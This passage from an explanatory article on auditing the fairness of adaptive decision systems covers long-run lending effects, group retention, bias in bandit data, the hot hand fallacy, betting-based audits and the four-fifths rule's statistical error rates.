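| Profit only | 20% | 70% | +7 | +24.5 |
| Equal rates, B twice as large as A | 40% | 40% | +8 | +14 |
| Equal rates, B ten times as large as A | 70% | 70% | −4 | +24.5 |

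The profit-only policy fails the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.29, but it raises group A's average score. It also widens the gap between the groups by 17.5 points. The policy in the last row passes with a ratio of 1.0 but lowers group A's average score.

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average score change against its approval rate, which they call an outcome curve. In this example, group A's curve peaks at an approval rate of 40% and falls below zero after 60%. They prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes decline if, as here, the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. A bank that has to equalise approval rates can cause improvement, stagnation or decline, whether the rule covers everyone in each group or only creditworthy people (equal opportunity, which equalises true positive rates). Decline is a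 particular danger when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets its policy mainly to suit the larger group.

Neither standard is always better for the disadvantaged group. If that group is very unequal internally, equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend it less than the bank would for profit alone. When measurement error makes the bank underestimate a group's scores, the bank lends that group too little, so both standards can help in more cases.

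### Many rounds of lending

D'Amour and colleagues extended this model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. Srinivasan, a co-author, describes the work in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). Two groups start with different credit scores, and a simulated bank decides which applicants get loans. Applicants may come back later with a higher or lower score. One version of the bank maximises profit, and the other does so subject to equal opportunity at each step.

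As in the one-step model, the equal-opportunity bank lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received significantly more loans over the whole simulation. Liu and colleagues based their one-step verdict only on credit scores. Srinivasan concludes that the group could count as better or worse off, depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to loans.

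The simulations also showed that equal true positive rates at every step do not produce equal rates over the whole run. Suppose the bank approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in one year and 80% in the next. Group 1 has 100 creditworthy applicants each year, while group 2 has 100 in the first year and only 40 in the second, because defaults have lowered its scores. Over both years, the bank approves 65% of creditworthy applicants from group 1 and 59% from group 2. This gap is a mix effect that the bank's own lending helped to cause.

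*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which simulates lending with 301,526 TransUnion credit scores, reverses a one-step conclusion more clearly. Under equal opportunity, an auditor who looked only at the first round would have recorded only active harm to one group. That harm did not dominate the long-run dynamics. Both groups reached favourable long-run positions, and the eventual result was better than the advantaged group's starting position.

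### Groups that leave

People can also respond to a policy by leaving. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe the number of users in a group by

N(t+1) = N(t) π(t) + β,

where π(t) is the share of users who stay and β is the number of newcomers in each period.

Suppose 100 new people from each of two groups try a speech recogniser every month, and anyone it misunderstands gives up on it. If it fails for 10% of group A's users and 30% of group B's each month, the groups will settle at 1,000 and 333 users. Its maker then retrains it to minimise errors among current users, and the failure rates become 7% and 35%. That lowers the overall rate among those users from 15% to 14%, so the maker sees an improvement. The groups then drift to 1,429 and 286 users, and the overall rate falls below 12%. Group B gets worse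 service than at the start, but it has too few users left to affect the overall rate much.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. This can happen under the same cut-off for everyone, equal selection rates, or their version of equal opportunity. The decline can accelerate if the decisions also slowly change people's characteristics. The groups keep their proportions if the policy equalises whatever makes people leave, which in this example is the failure rate. A recogniser that failed for 20% of each group would keep 500 users in each, but group A's failure rate would be double its starting rate.

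Departures can also make a policy look fairer. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from each group and nobody else. Each month 100 new people apply from each group, and 75 of those in group A and 25 of those in group B are creditworthy. Approved applicants all repay and apply again the next month, and rejected applicants leave for good.

| | Applicants, A | Approved, A | Applicants, B | Approved, B | Impact ratio |
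|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Month 2 | 160 | 67.5% | 120 | 30% | 0.44 |
| Long run | 400 | 75% | 200 | 50% | 0.67 |

The bank satisfies equal opportunity every month, yet group B shrinks from half of all applicants to a third. The bank's policy stays the same, but the impact ratio doubles because the later figures include many returning customers and exclude everyone the bank rejected earlier. An auditor could detect this by following everyone who applied in the first month. After two rounds of decisions, 48 of the original 100 people from group A would remain, but only 16 from group B.

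Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate this survivor effect over five steps. Creditworthy applicants leave after two rejections in a row. Rejected applicants also leave if they see that, among their acquaintances, the bank turns down their own group more often. When the bank followed no fairness rule, departures hid some of its unfairness. Measured unfairness was lower than in a version where nobody could leave, though it still rose over time, from 0.096 to 0.244.

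The verdict also depends on the metric. Between the second and fifth steps, the gap between the groups' retention rates narrowed from 26.6 to 14 percentage points, but by the fifth step only 15% of all applicants remained. If the groups were equal in size, as the design roughly ensures, about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained at the second step, and about 8% and 22% at the fifth. The ratio of the disadvantaged group's rate to the other group's therefore fell from 0.68 to 0.36.

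Rejected people can be missing even from a single window, because a bank learns who repays only among those it approves. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero overall. For equal opportunity, checking only accepted people cannot reveal a gap, since the approval rate among creditworthy people who were accepted is always 100%. They predict the missing outcomes and limit the error this introduces. In partly synthetic tests, their algorithm was about as fair as one given every true outcome.

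### Simulations and theory from 2025 and 2026

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines changes in wealth with changes in who applies for loans. Its simulated bank serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census data. Groups apply more often if they are richer or have recently had more loans. The researchers trained the bank's program to anticipate these responses and penalised it for unequal true positive rates.

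The program soon brought the difference in approval rates down to 0.01, after which the penalty had little effect. Men, who started out richer, went on to apply for and receive four times as many loans per person as women. The final wealth gap was 1,087 units, compared with 1,181 for a program optimised for profit alone. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. When the researchers penalised the wealth gap itself, the gap fell to 46.5 units, and the bank kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

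These results support the earlier finding that inequality can grow despite parity in decisions, and that a group can withdraw while the bank meets its standard. They cannot confirm that such a standard makes a group poorer, because no group's average wealth can fall in this simulator, where a repaid loan adds to a borrower's wealth and a default leaves it unchanged.

Averaging over ten runs can also hide large gaps in individual runs. A program designed to raise the lower of the two true positive rates had an average wealth gap of only 208, with a standard deviation of 1,329. If the gaps had all favoured the same group, the standard deviation could not have been above about 660, so large gaps in favour of men in some runs must have cancelled large gaps in favour of women in others.

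*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) shows that inequality can appear even between groups that start identical. In its model, a college admits the most able people from each generation and treats both groups alike. People who attend are likely to be able in the next generation. The groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly creates gaps between them, especially when the groups are small and places are scarce. If the college has places for 30% of people and succeeds with 90% of its students, the model's equations imply that a small gap takes about five generations to halve.

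The gap becomes permanent if people who miss out on college get a small extra chance of success whenever their own group is ahead. With the same college, and no other route to success for those it rejects, an extra chance of 15 percentage points is enough to leave the other group with no able members. An observer with only three or four generations of data could easily mistake a permanent gap for a temporary one, or the reverse.

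An average over a whole simulation can also hide the direction in which a system is changing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) therefore reports trends separately from averages for several systems in Baltimore. In 75% of scenarios, one of these systems, long-term KDE, had the slowest change in how equally it shared police among neighbourhoods. Slow change may be reassuring if the starting point is fair, but it can also mean that an unfair pattern persists.

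### Assumed horizons and responses

Researchers who build these models choose how people respond to decisions and when to stop measuring the effects. Liu and colleagues chose a single round because a system's designers usually know when they will next evaluate it, and because over longer periods wider economic changes may matter more than lending. They also assumed that rejected applicants keep their old scores. In the lending example, suppose each rejection instead lowers the applicant's score by 25 points, perhaps because they turn to a more expensive lender. The profit-only policy would then lower group A's average by 13 points, and the equal-rates policy in the last row of the table would lower it by 11.5. The equal-rates policy, which had looked more harmful to group A, would now be the less harmful of the two.

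The effect of a decision on people's effort is just as hard to predict. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study in which approval can give people a "leg-up" or reduce their motivation to stay qualified. A fairness rule helped only when the leg-up effect was stronger.

Researchers can vary such assumptions to test how far a conclusion depends on them, but a simulation cannot establish how real applicants behave. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns from data and does not need a known formula linking predictions to later outcomes. The method limits the probability of returning a model with unfair delayed effects. To use it, a bank needs records of what happened to people after its decisions and must choose how long to follow them.

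## Statistical errors in records that an agent generates itself

A bank that stops lending to a group after a few early defaults cannot find out whether those defaults were bad luck. Its records will show a low repayment rate for the group, and no later loans will correct it. This happens even if the bank's decisions have no effect on anyone's finances, because an adaptive agent's early results determine what data it collects next. The usual formulas for averages, margins of error and significance tests assume that data collection does not depend on earlier results.

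### Actions that the agent drops

Suppose an agent tries to get heads from two fair coins, A and B. It flips each coin once, then makes a third flip with the coin that has more heads, or with A if they tie.

| First two flips | Coin flipped third | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| A heads, B tails | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| A tails, B heads | B | 0 | 0.75 |
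| Both tails | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both coins land heads half the time, but each has an expected average of only 0.4375. If A starts with heads, it always gets another flip, which pulls its average down towards one half. If it starts with tails, it gets another flip only half the time, and otherwise its average stays at zero.

The example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017). If the true rates of heads are μ₁ for coin A and μ₂ for coin B, the expected averages are too low by ½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for A and ½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for B. These errors can differ enough to make the better coin look slightly worse. With true rates of 0.90 for A and 0.87 for B, the expected averages are 0.861 for A and 0.864 for B.

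Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never positive, for any number of actions and rounds, if the agent meets two conditions. First, a higher average for an action must never make the agent less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, when the agent does not choose an action, that action's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Common bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, meet both conditions.

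More data does not always remove the bias. In simulations of 500 rounds, a greedy algorithm, which always picks the action with the highest average so far, sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best action, and the bias in that action's average levelled off without disappearing. An algorithm that adds a bonus to the scores of rarely tried actions soon had an almost unbiased average for the best action but still underestimated the others.

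An auditor who has many runs can remove the bias by pooling them. In 400 repetitions of the two-coin example, the agent flips A about 700 times and gets about 350 heads, so A's pooled rate is 0.5. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove the general rule behind this:

bias of an action's average = −Cov(average, number of uses) / expected number of uses.

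The covariance is positive when the agent uses an action more after good results. Averaging the runs' rates gives a run with one flip as much weight as a run with two, and the one-flip runs are disproportionately the unlucky ones. Pooling fixes this by giving every flip equal weight, but only if each action's true success rate stays the same. If the rates change, pooling brings back the mix effect. Pooling also doesn't help an auditor who has the record of only one deployment.

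### Stopping and choosing

Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie's paper misleading for practitioners, because its theorem applies only when the action and the stopping time are chosen in advance. The bias is positive if someone stops collecting data once the results look good, or picks an action because its results look good.

Suppose an auditor examines an agent's decisions one at a time, stops at the first violation, and reports a violation rate of one divided by the number of decisions examined. If the true violation rate is μ, the expected reported rate is μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ). An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of decisions would have an expected reported rate of 15.8%. Dividing total violations by total decisions across many such audits would give the correct rate, because the audits would examine an average of 20 decisions per violation.

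Choosing a window after seeing the data can also mislead. If a program has a 10% chance of error on each decision all year and makes 400 decisions a month, its monthly error rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. On average, the worst of the 12 months will have an error rate of about 12.4% and the best about 7.6%. A critic could quote the worst month and the program's maker the best, and both figures would be correct even though the program had not changed.

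In a bandit experiment, dropping weak actions pushes averages down, while stopping when there is a winner and reporting that winner push them up. For lil' UCB, a method for finding the best of several actions, Shin and colleagues prove that the upward effects always outweigh the downward one. A vendor that ran lil' UCB until it had a winner would therefore overstate the winner's success rate, on average.

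### Testing batch by batch

The usual test of whether two actions differ divides the difference between their pooled averages by its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. If the actions are equally good, the result should follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. In *Inference for Batched Bandits*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) study bandits that act on a whole batch of users before updating, as many apps and online courses do. They prove that with common bandit algorithms, the test result for equally good actions does not follow a normal distribution, however large the batches.

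If one action is clearly better, the bandit comes to favour it, and the split between the actions in later batches is predictable. If the actions are equal, a chance lead in the first batch determines the split in the second. One run may use action A for most of the second batch while another hardly uses it, and larger batches do not remove this variation. The pooled average then combines chance results from the first batch with an amount of new data that depends on those results. The same problem affects actions that differ only slightly. In simulations of such cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time.

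Zhang and colleagues get a valid test by comparing the actions within each batch. Let Dₜ be the difference between their averages in batch t, aₜ and bₜ the number of times the agent used each action, n the size of the batch, σ² the variance of the outcomes and T the number of batches. The test statistic is

Z = (1/√T) Σ Dₜ √(aₜbₜ / nσ²).

The agent's probability of choosing each action is set when a batch begins, so each batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. If the actions are equally good and the batches are large, each term in the sum is roughly normal with the same spread, whatever happened earlier, and so is Z. Comparing the actions within batches also removes any drift that affects both equally, such as users losing interest in an app.

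Zhang and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with 25 users per batch. The pooled test raised too many false alarms. A method that reweights the pooled data also did so when there were fewer than about 300 observations. With 500 or more, the reweighting method was reliable, and it detected real differences slightly more often than the batch-by-batch test as long as conditions stayed the same. When both actions' success rates drifted over time, only the batch-by-batch test was guaranteed not to raise too many false alarms, and it could be much better at finding real differences. It also needs less information from the agent's maker. According to *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023), the reweighting methods assume that the analyst knows how the agent chose its actions. The batch-by-batch test needs only the outcomes, counts and update times.

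The test cannot assess an action the agent has dropped completely, because it requires the agent to keep using both actions in every batch. It can also miss a difference that changes sign between batches, because batches in which A does better cancel out those in which B does. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues provide a separate confidence interval for each batch, with a joint guarantee that covers all of them.

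### Rates per run and the hot hand

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one violation makes another more likely at the next step. For each run, the auditor calculates the share of violations followed by another violation, then averages these shares over the runs. This gives the wrong answer even if the agent does not adapt, as coin flips show. Of the 16 possible sequences of four flips, 14 have at least one head followed by another flip.

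| Share of heads followed by a head | Sequences | Heads with a next flip | Followed by a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HHHH, THHH, TTHH | 6 | 6 |
| 2/3 | HHHT | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | HHTH, HHTT, HTHH, THHT | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | HTHT, HTTH, HTTT, THTH, THTT, TTHT | 7 | 0 |
| All 14 | | 24 | 12 |

The average of the 14 shares is 17/42, or about 0.405, but the pooled share is 12/24, or one half. The six sequences with a share of zero carry 43% of the weight in the average but contain only 29% of the heads. An auditor who averaged over runs would conclude that violations make further violations less likely, when they have no effect.

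In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) prove that for any number of independent flips, the expected share of heads after a streak of heads is lower than the true chance of heads. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35. In *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, Gusfield (2015) criticised two *New York Times* articles for reporting the 40.5% as if it were the chance of a head after a head, which is one half. Gusfield acknowledges that Miller and Sanjurjo do not confuse the two.

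An agent that chooses when to act can exploit the difference between a success rate pooled over all its predictions and one averaged across windows. A forecaster who predicts tails after every head in a series of fair coin flips will be right half the time overall. But if a client computes the success rate separately for each window of four flips and averages the results, the expected score is 59.5%. Miller and Sanjurjo give a similar example, in which a forecaster of daily share prices predicts a reversal after every streak and has an expected success rate above chance over three months.

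The bias matters for a long dispute in psychology. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 college basketball players take up to 100 shots each, to test whether players have a "hot hand". On average the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that, on this measure, a player with a constant 50% chance of making each shot would be expected to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Correcting for the bias, using each player's own shooting rate, raised the average difference from 3 percentage points to 13, which was statistically significant.

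Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reached a more cautious conclusion from the same data. They tested each player separately and allowed for the number of tests. Only one of the 26 had a record clearly inconsistent with chance. That player made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. Without that player, they found little evidence of streaks. They also argue that the experiments were too small to detect streaks of a plausible size, so the other players' results do not show that the hot hand is absent.

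Pooling all the players' shots would not have settled the matter. According to *hot hand explanation again* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, no simple weighted average gives the right answer for real players. One reason is that players differ in ability. Suppose one player makes 70% of shots and another makes 30%, each takes 100 shots, and neither is streaky. Most of the shots that follow a hit come from the better player, so the pooled success rate is about 58% after a hit and 42% after a miss. This 16-point gap looks like a hot hand but comes entirely from the difference in ability.

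A permutation test avoids both errors. The analyst shuffles the order of each player's shots many times and checks whether the real order is streakier than the shuffled ones. Every shuffled record has the same length and the same number of hits as the real one, so it has the same bias. Miller and Sanjurjo still found a significant average effect with this test. An auditor can shuffle an agent's decisions within each run, but should not shuffle across a policy update. If an update raised the violation rate, violations would cluster after it, and the auditor would mistake the policy change for a streak.

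### Repeated looks

A significance test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test planned in advance. An auditor who tests a fair program on a fresh batch of data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a 64% chance in 20 months. Choosing the window after seeing the data increases the chance further, because a year of daily figures contains 66,795 possible windows of consecutive days. Many of them overlap, so the false-alarm rate rises less than it would with that many independent tests, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the auditor searched.

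A standard correction is to demand stronger evidence with each test. If the auditor tests the first batch at a significance level of 2.5% and halves the level for each later batch, the total chance of a false alarm can never exceed 5%. By the tenth batch, however, the level is about 0.005%, and the test will detect only very large differences.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one for fairness audits from an imaginary bettor who starts with $1 and bets that a program is unfair. At each step the bettor sees one decision from each group, where Y is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The bettor's wealth K changes by

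Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Yₜᴬ − Yₜᴮ)),

where λₜ is the size and direction of the bet, which the bettor has to fix before seeing the pair.

With λ at 0.5, the bettor's wealth grows by half if the program accepts the person from group A and rejects the one from group B, falls by half in the opposite case, and stays the same if the program treats both alike. If the program is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises the alarm only at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole life of the program.

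If the program accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the bettor wins on 40% of pairs and loses on 10%, and typically needs a little over 30 pairs to reach $20. In practice the bettor doesn't know which group the program favours, so the method of Chugg and colleagues starts with no bet and adjusts λ after each pair. For a gap Δ and a false-alarm rate α, they prove that the expected number of pairs before an alarm grows no faster than

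(1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)).

Halving the gap between the groups roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. If the standard allows a small gap, the auditor can run two bets, one that the first group is favoured by more than the tolerance and one that the second group is, and raise the alarm if either bet grows to 40 times its initial stake.

The program may change its policy any number of times, provided that the two groups' acceptance rates are equal at each step. This makes the test well suited to adaptive agents, but the auditor has to pair people who faced the same policy. In the two-month hiring example, an auditor who paired applicants in order of arrival would match 60 applicants from group A in the generous month with 60 from group B in the strict month. The bettor's winnings would soon grow large, even though the program treated both groups alike in each month.

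Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data, with models that accepted deserving members of different groups at unequal rates. They compared it with permutation tests on successive batches. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests raised far too many false alarms. They occasionally detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. With the halving correction, they were slower than the betting test. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected permutation tests exceeded their permitted false-alarm rate, because shuffling assumes that the data come from an unchanging source. The betting test stayed within its limit. The experiments compared the betting test only with tests designed for a fixed sample, and the model changed in a single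 planned switch, not through continual learning.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does much less to limit missed breaches. If a program is unfair for a while and then becomes fair again, the bettor may not have time to reach $20. A program that alternates between favouring A and favouring B can also go undetected, because a bettor who has learned to back one side loses when the program switches. *Bet on Features* (2026) proves a related result for programs that forecast quantiles, such as the level that demand will stay below nine times out of ten. An audit that ignores some features of the cases can have a correct false-alarm rate and still have no power to detect errors that depend on those features. Letting the bettor use those features solves this problem. If the hiring program favours A in odd months and B in even ones, a bettor who takes the month into account can win in both.

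Even when an alarm is valid, the measured gap between two actions can still be inaccurate. Shin and colleagues simulated a sequential test that stops once one action is far enough ahead. When the test stopped, the leading action's average was too high and the other's was too low, whether or not the two really differed. To estimate the size of a gap, an auditor needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals whose guarantee holds at all times simultaneously.

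*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds such intervals for records that language models label and people partly check. Earlier results can influence which cases people check next. The method corrects for this selection by dividing by each case's chance of being checked, as Fiez and colleagues did with bandits. It tests each possible value of the average with a set of bets and keeps the values that none of the bets has ruled out.

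### How far back to look

An auditor estimating an agent's current violation rate needs a window long enough to limit noise and short enough to exclude outdated behavior. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day, and its violation rate has risen by 0.1 percentage points a day to 10% today.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.0 points | 0 | 3.0 points |
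| 7 days | 1.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 14 days | 0.8 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 60 days | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

The 60-day figure is no better than the one-day figure, but it looks far more precise because an ordinary margin of error reflects only the noise. The best window in this example is about 12 days, but it would be about three days if the rate rose eight times as fast.

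Auditors seldom know in advance how fast an agent is changing. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023, revised 2025) choose the window from the data. Their method, which they call "expansion until proven guilty", starts with the most recent period and tries longer and longer windows. It tests each window's estimate on the data in every shorter window, and rejects the longer window if its estimate ever fits worse than the shorter window's own estimate by more than a set threshold. It then uses the longest window that passes every test.

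For an average, this means checking whether the long window's average is close enough to each shorter window's. In the table's example, the expected average is 9.4% over 14 days and 7.1% over 60. With a tolerance of two standard errors, about 1.6 percentage points for the 14-day window, the method would reject the 60-day window and choose 14 days.

Huang and Wang tested the method on electricity demand and on nurse staffing, using records of visits to New York City emergency departments. Staffing decisions based on data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as decisions based on the previous week's data. Their method cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various alternatives. They also proved that its worst-case performance is close to the best any method could achieve, and that it requires no information about how fast conditions change.

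The method chooses a window after seeing the data, but it is much safer than searching for the worst month because the auditor fixes the rule in advance, and the rule selects the longest stable period rather than an extreme result. The ordinary margin of error for the chosen window still does not account for the selection. The theory also assumes that data from different periods are independent, which is reasonable for hospital visits but not for an agent whose past results determine what it does next. The method estimates the agent's current conduct, so it does not suit a standard that covers a fixed period, such as a calendar year.

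## The four-fifths rule under statistical test

An impact ratio of 0.7 fails the four-fifths rule whether it comes from 20 applicants or 20,000. The ratio makes no allowance for chance, so the number of decisions in the window largely determines how often the rule flags a fair employer or passes an unfair one. By 1979 researchers were calculating both kinds of error. Software developers have since built the same ratio into programs as a target, which gives an adaptive agent an incentive to adjust its decisions to meet that target.

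### The 1978 text

Four federal agencies issued the rule in 1978 as section 1607.4D of their guidelines on employee selection. Under it, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact and a higher one generally is not. A smaller difference in selection rates may still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

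Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to Californian guidance of 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, but they quote an account that describes it as a compromise between one camp that wanted 70% and another that wanted 90%. Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984), in *What Happened in Hazelwood*, report that California at first required both a low ratio and a statistically significant difference. The significance tests came to matter much less because the state's compliance officers had trouble carrying them out.

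One of the guidelines' two provisions on aggregation allows evidence from a longer period when numbers are small, but only where the employer's figures already indicate adverse impact. A longer window can therefore clear an employer who fails on small numbers, but the guidelines have no matching provision for an employer who passes on small numbers.

The other provision, section 1607.4C, concerns the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process for a job. If the bottom line shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine the separate stages. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B pass a test, and an interviewer then accepts 50% of the remaining A applicants and 80% of the remaining B applicants. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 40%, so the agencies would not usually examine the test, even though its ratio of 0.63 fails the four-fifths rule. In 1982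 the Supreme Court limited employers' use of the bottom line as a defence. Small gaps can also accumulate across stages. If the same group is ahead at every stage, the overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios, so two stages that each pass with a ratio of 0.85 give an overall ratio of 0.72, which fails.

### How often the rule is wrong

Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated the rule's error rates for samples from two and three groups. The rule can produce a false alarm, signaling adverse impact when every group has the same chance of passing, or miss a breach, signaling nothing when one group truly has a lower chance. Greenberg concluded that both error rates would be high in many situations.

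A binomial calculation, which treats each applicant's outcome as an independent coin toss, shows the sizes involved. The true ratio is 0.7 in the last two rows of this table.

| True selection rates | Error | 100 applicants per group | 1,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | False alarm | 11% | almost 0 |
| 10% and 10% | False alarm | 59% | 10% |
| 50% and 35% | Missed breach | 22% | 0.6% |
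| 10% and 7% | Missed breach | 39% | 19% |

The errors depend on the number of people selected as well as the number who apply. If an agent becomes more selective, its impact ratio therefore becomes less reliable, even if the number of applicants stays the same.

Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, worked out exact probabilities for employers who decide in advance how many people to select. An employer who fills 20 places by drawing names from a hat containing 100 people from each of two groups has a 48% chance of failing the rule, because an 11–9 split passes with a ratio of 0.82 but a 12–8 split fails with 0.67.

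Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who select in two stages. Their first study drew both groups of applicants from identical populations, in pools of 200, 400 or 2,000, yet the rule often signalled adverse impact. According to a course outline of the paper, the false-alarm rate was 10% to 35% when the employer was selective and 12% of a pool of 200 were minority applicants. Such a pool contains only 24 minority applicants, so one or two selections can change the result. Adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms.

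Their second study used realistic differences in test scores between groups. According to the outline, an employer who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview would break the rule about 75% of the time. The groups' scores did differ in the simulation, so these violations are not all false alarms. The ratio cannot show whether such a difference reflects an unfair test, a real difference in job skills or both.

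### Monthly and yearly checks

Suppose a fair program selects 40% of applicants from each group, and 100 people from each group apply every month. The program has about a 20% chance of failing the rule in any given month. If different people apply each month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

| Window | Applicants per group | Chance that one check fails | Chance of any failure in a year |
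|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 100 | 20% | 93% |
| Quarter | 300 | 3% | 10% |
| Year | 1,200 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Monthly checks make this program look worse than yearly checks do, so people can choose the interval that supports their case for or against it. The yearly check gives the right answer here because the program never changes. It could mislead if the program changed during the year, as in the two-month hiring example.

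### Pass rates and failure rates

If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. The failure rates are 2% and 10%, a ratio of 0.2, so a regulator who applied the threshold to failures would find a severe disparity in the same data.

Meier and colleagues describe a court case about an employer that turned away applicants with a conviction. The employer rejected 174 of 3,282 Black applicants and 118 of 5,206 white applicants for this reason. The ratio of selection rates was 0.97, but Black applicants were 2.3 times as likely to be rejected because of a conviction, and the court found adverse impact.

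For selective employers, the ratio of selection rates is a stricter measure than the difference between them. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points, even though it turns away far more Black applicants because of the gap.

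An adaptive agent can move between these situations just by changing its cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's.

| Cut-off | A selected | B selected | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 84% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Strict | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 0.95 |

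The agent scores applicants the same way throughout and applies the same cut-off to both groups. It passes the four-fifths rule in a lenient month and fails it in a strict one, while the ratio of rejection rates moves the opposite way. A drop in the impact ratio over time is therefore weak evidence that an agent has started treating one group worse, unless its overall selection rate has stayed about the same.

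The difference in percentage points is the same for passing and failing, which is an advantage over either ratio. But it treats a fall from 52% to 50% like a fall from 2% to 0%. The odds ratio also gives consistent results for passing and failing. For pass rates of 90% and 98%, it is (90/10)/(98/2), or 0.18. Meier and colleagues point out that analysts have to choose an index before any statistical analysis, because a significance test cannot show which kind of gap matters.

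### Significance tests

Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 48% of group B. The ratio of 0.96 passes the four-fifths rule however many people apply. Shoben (1978), in *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing*, recommended testing the difference between the two rates instead. Such a test uses the statistic

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for everyone together. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 applicants per group z is about 0.9, which chance easily explains. With 10,000 it is about 2.8, which chance would produce less than once in 100 trials.

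Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, warn that a statistically significant result does not show that a gap is large, and that a non-significant one does not show that the groups' true rates are equal. They also write that section 1607.4 does not discuss statistical significance, but the rule's exceptions mention it twice.

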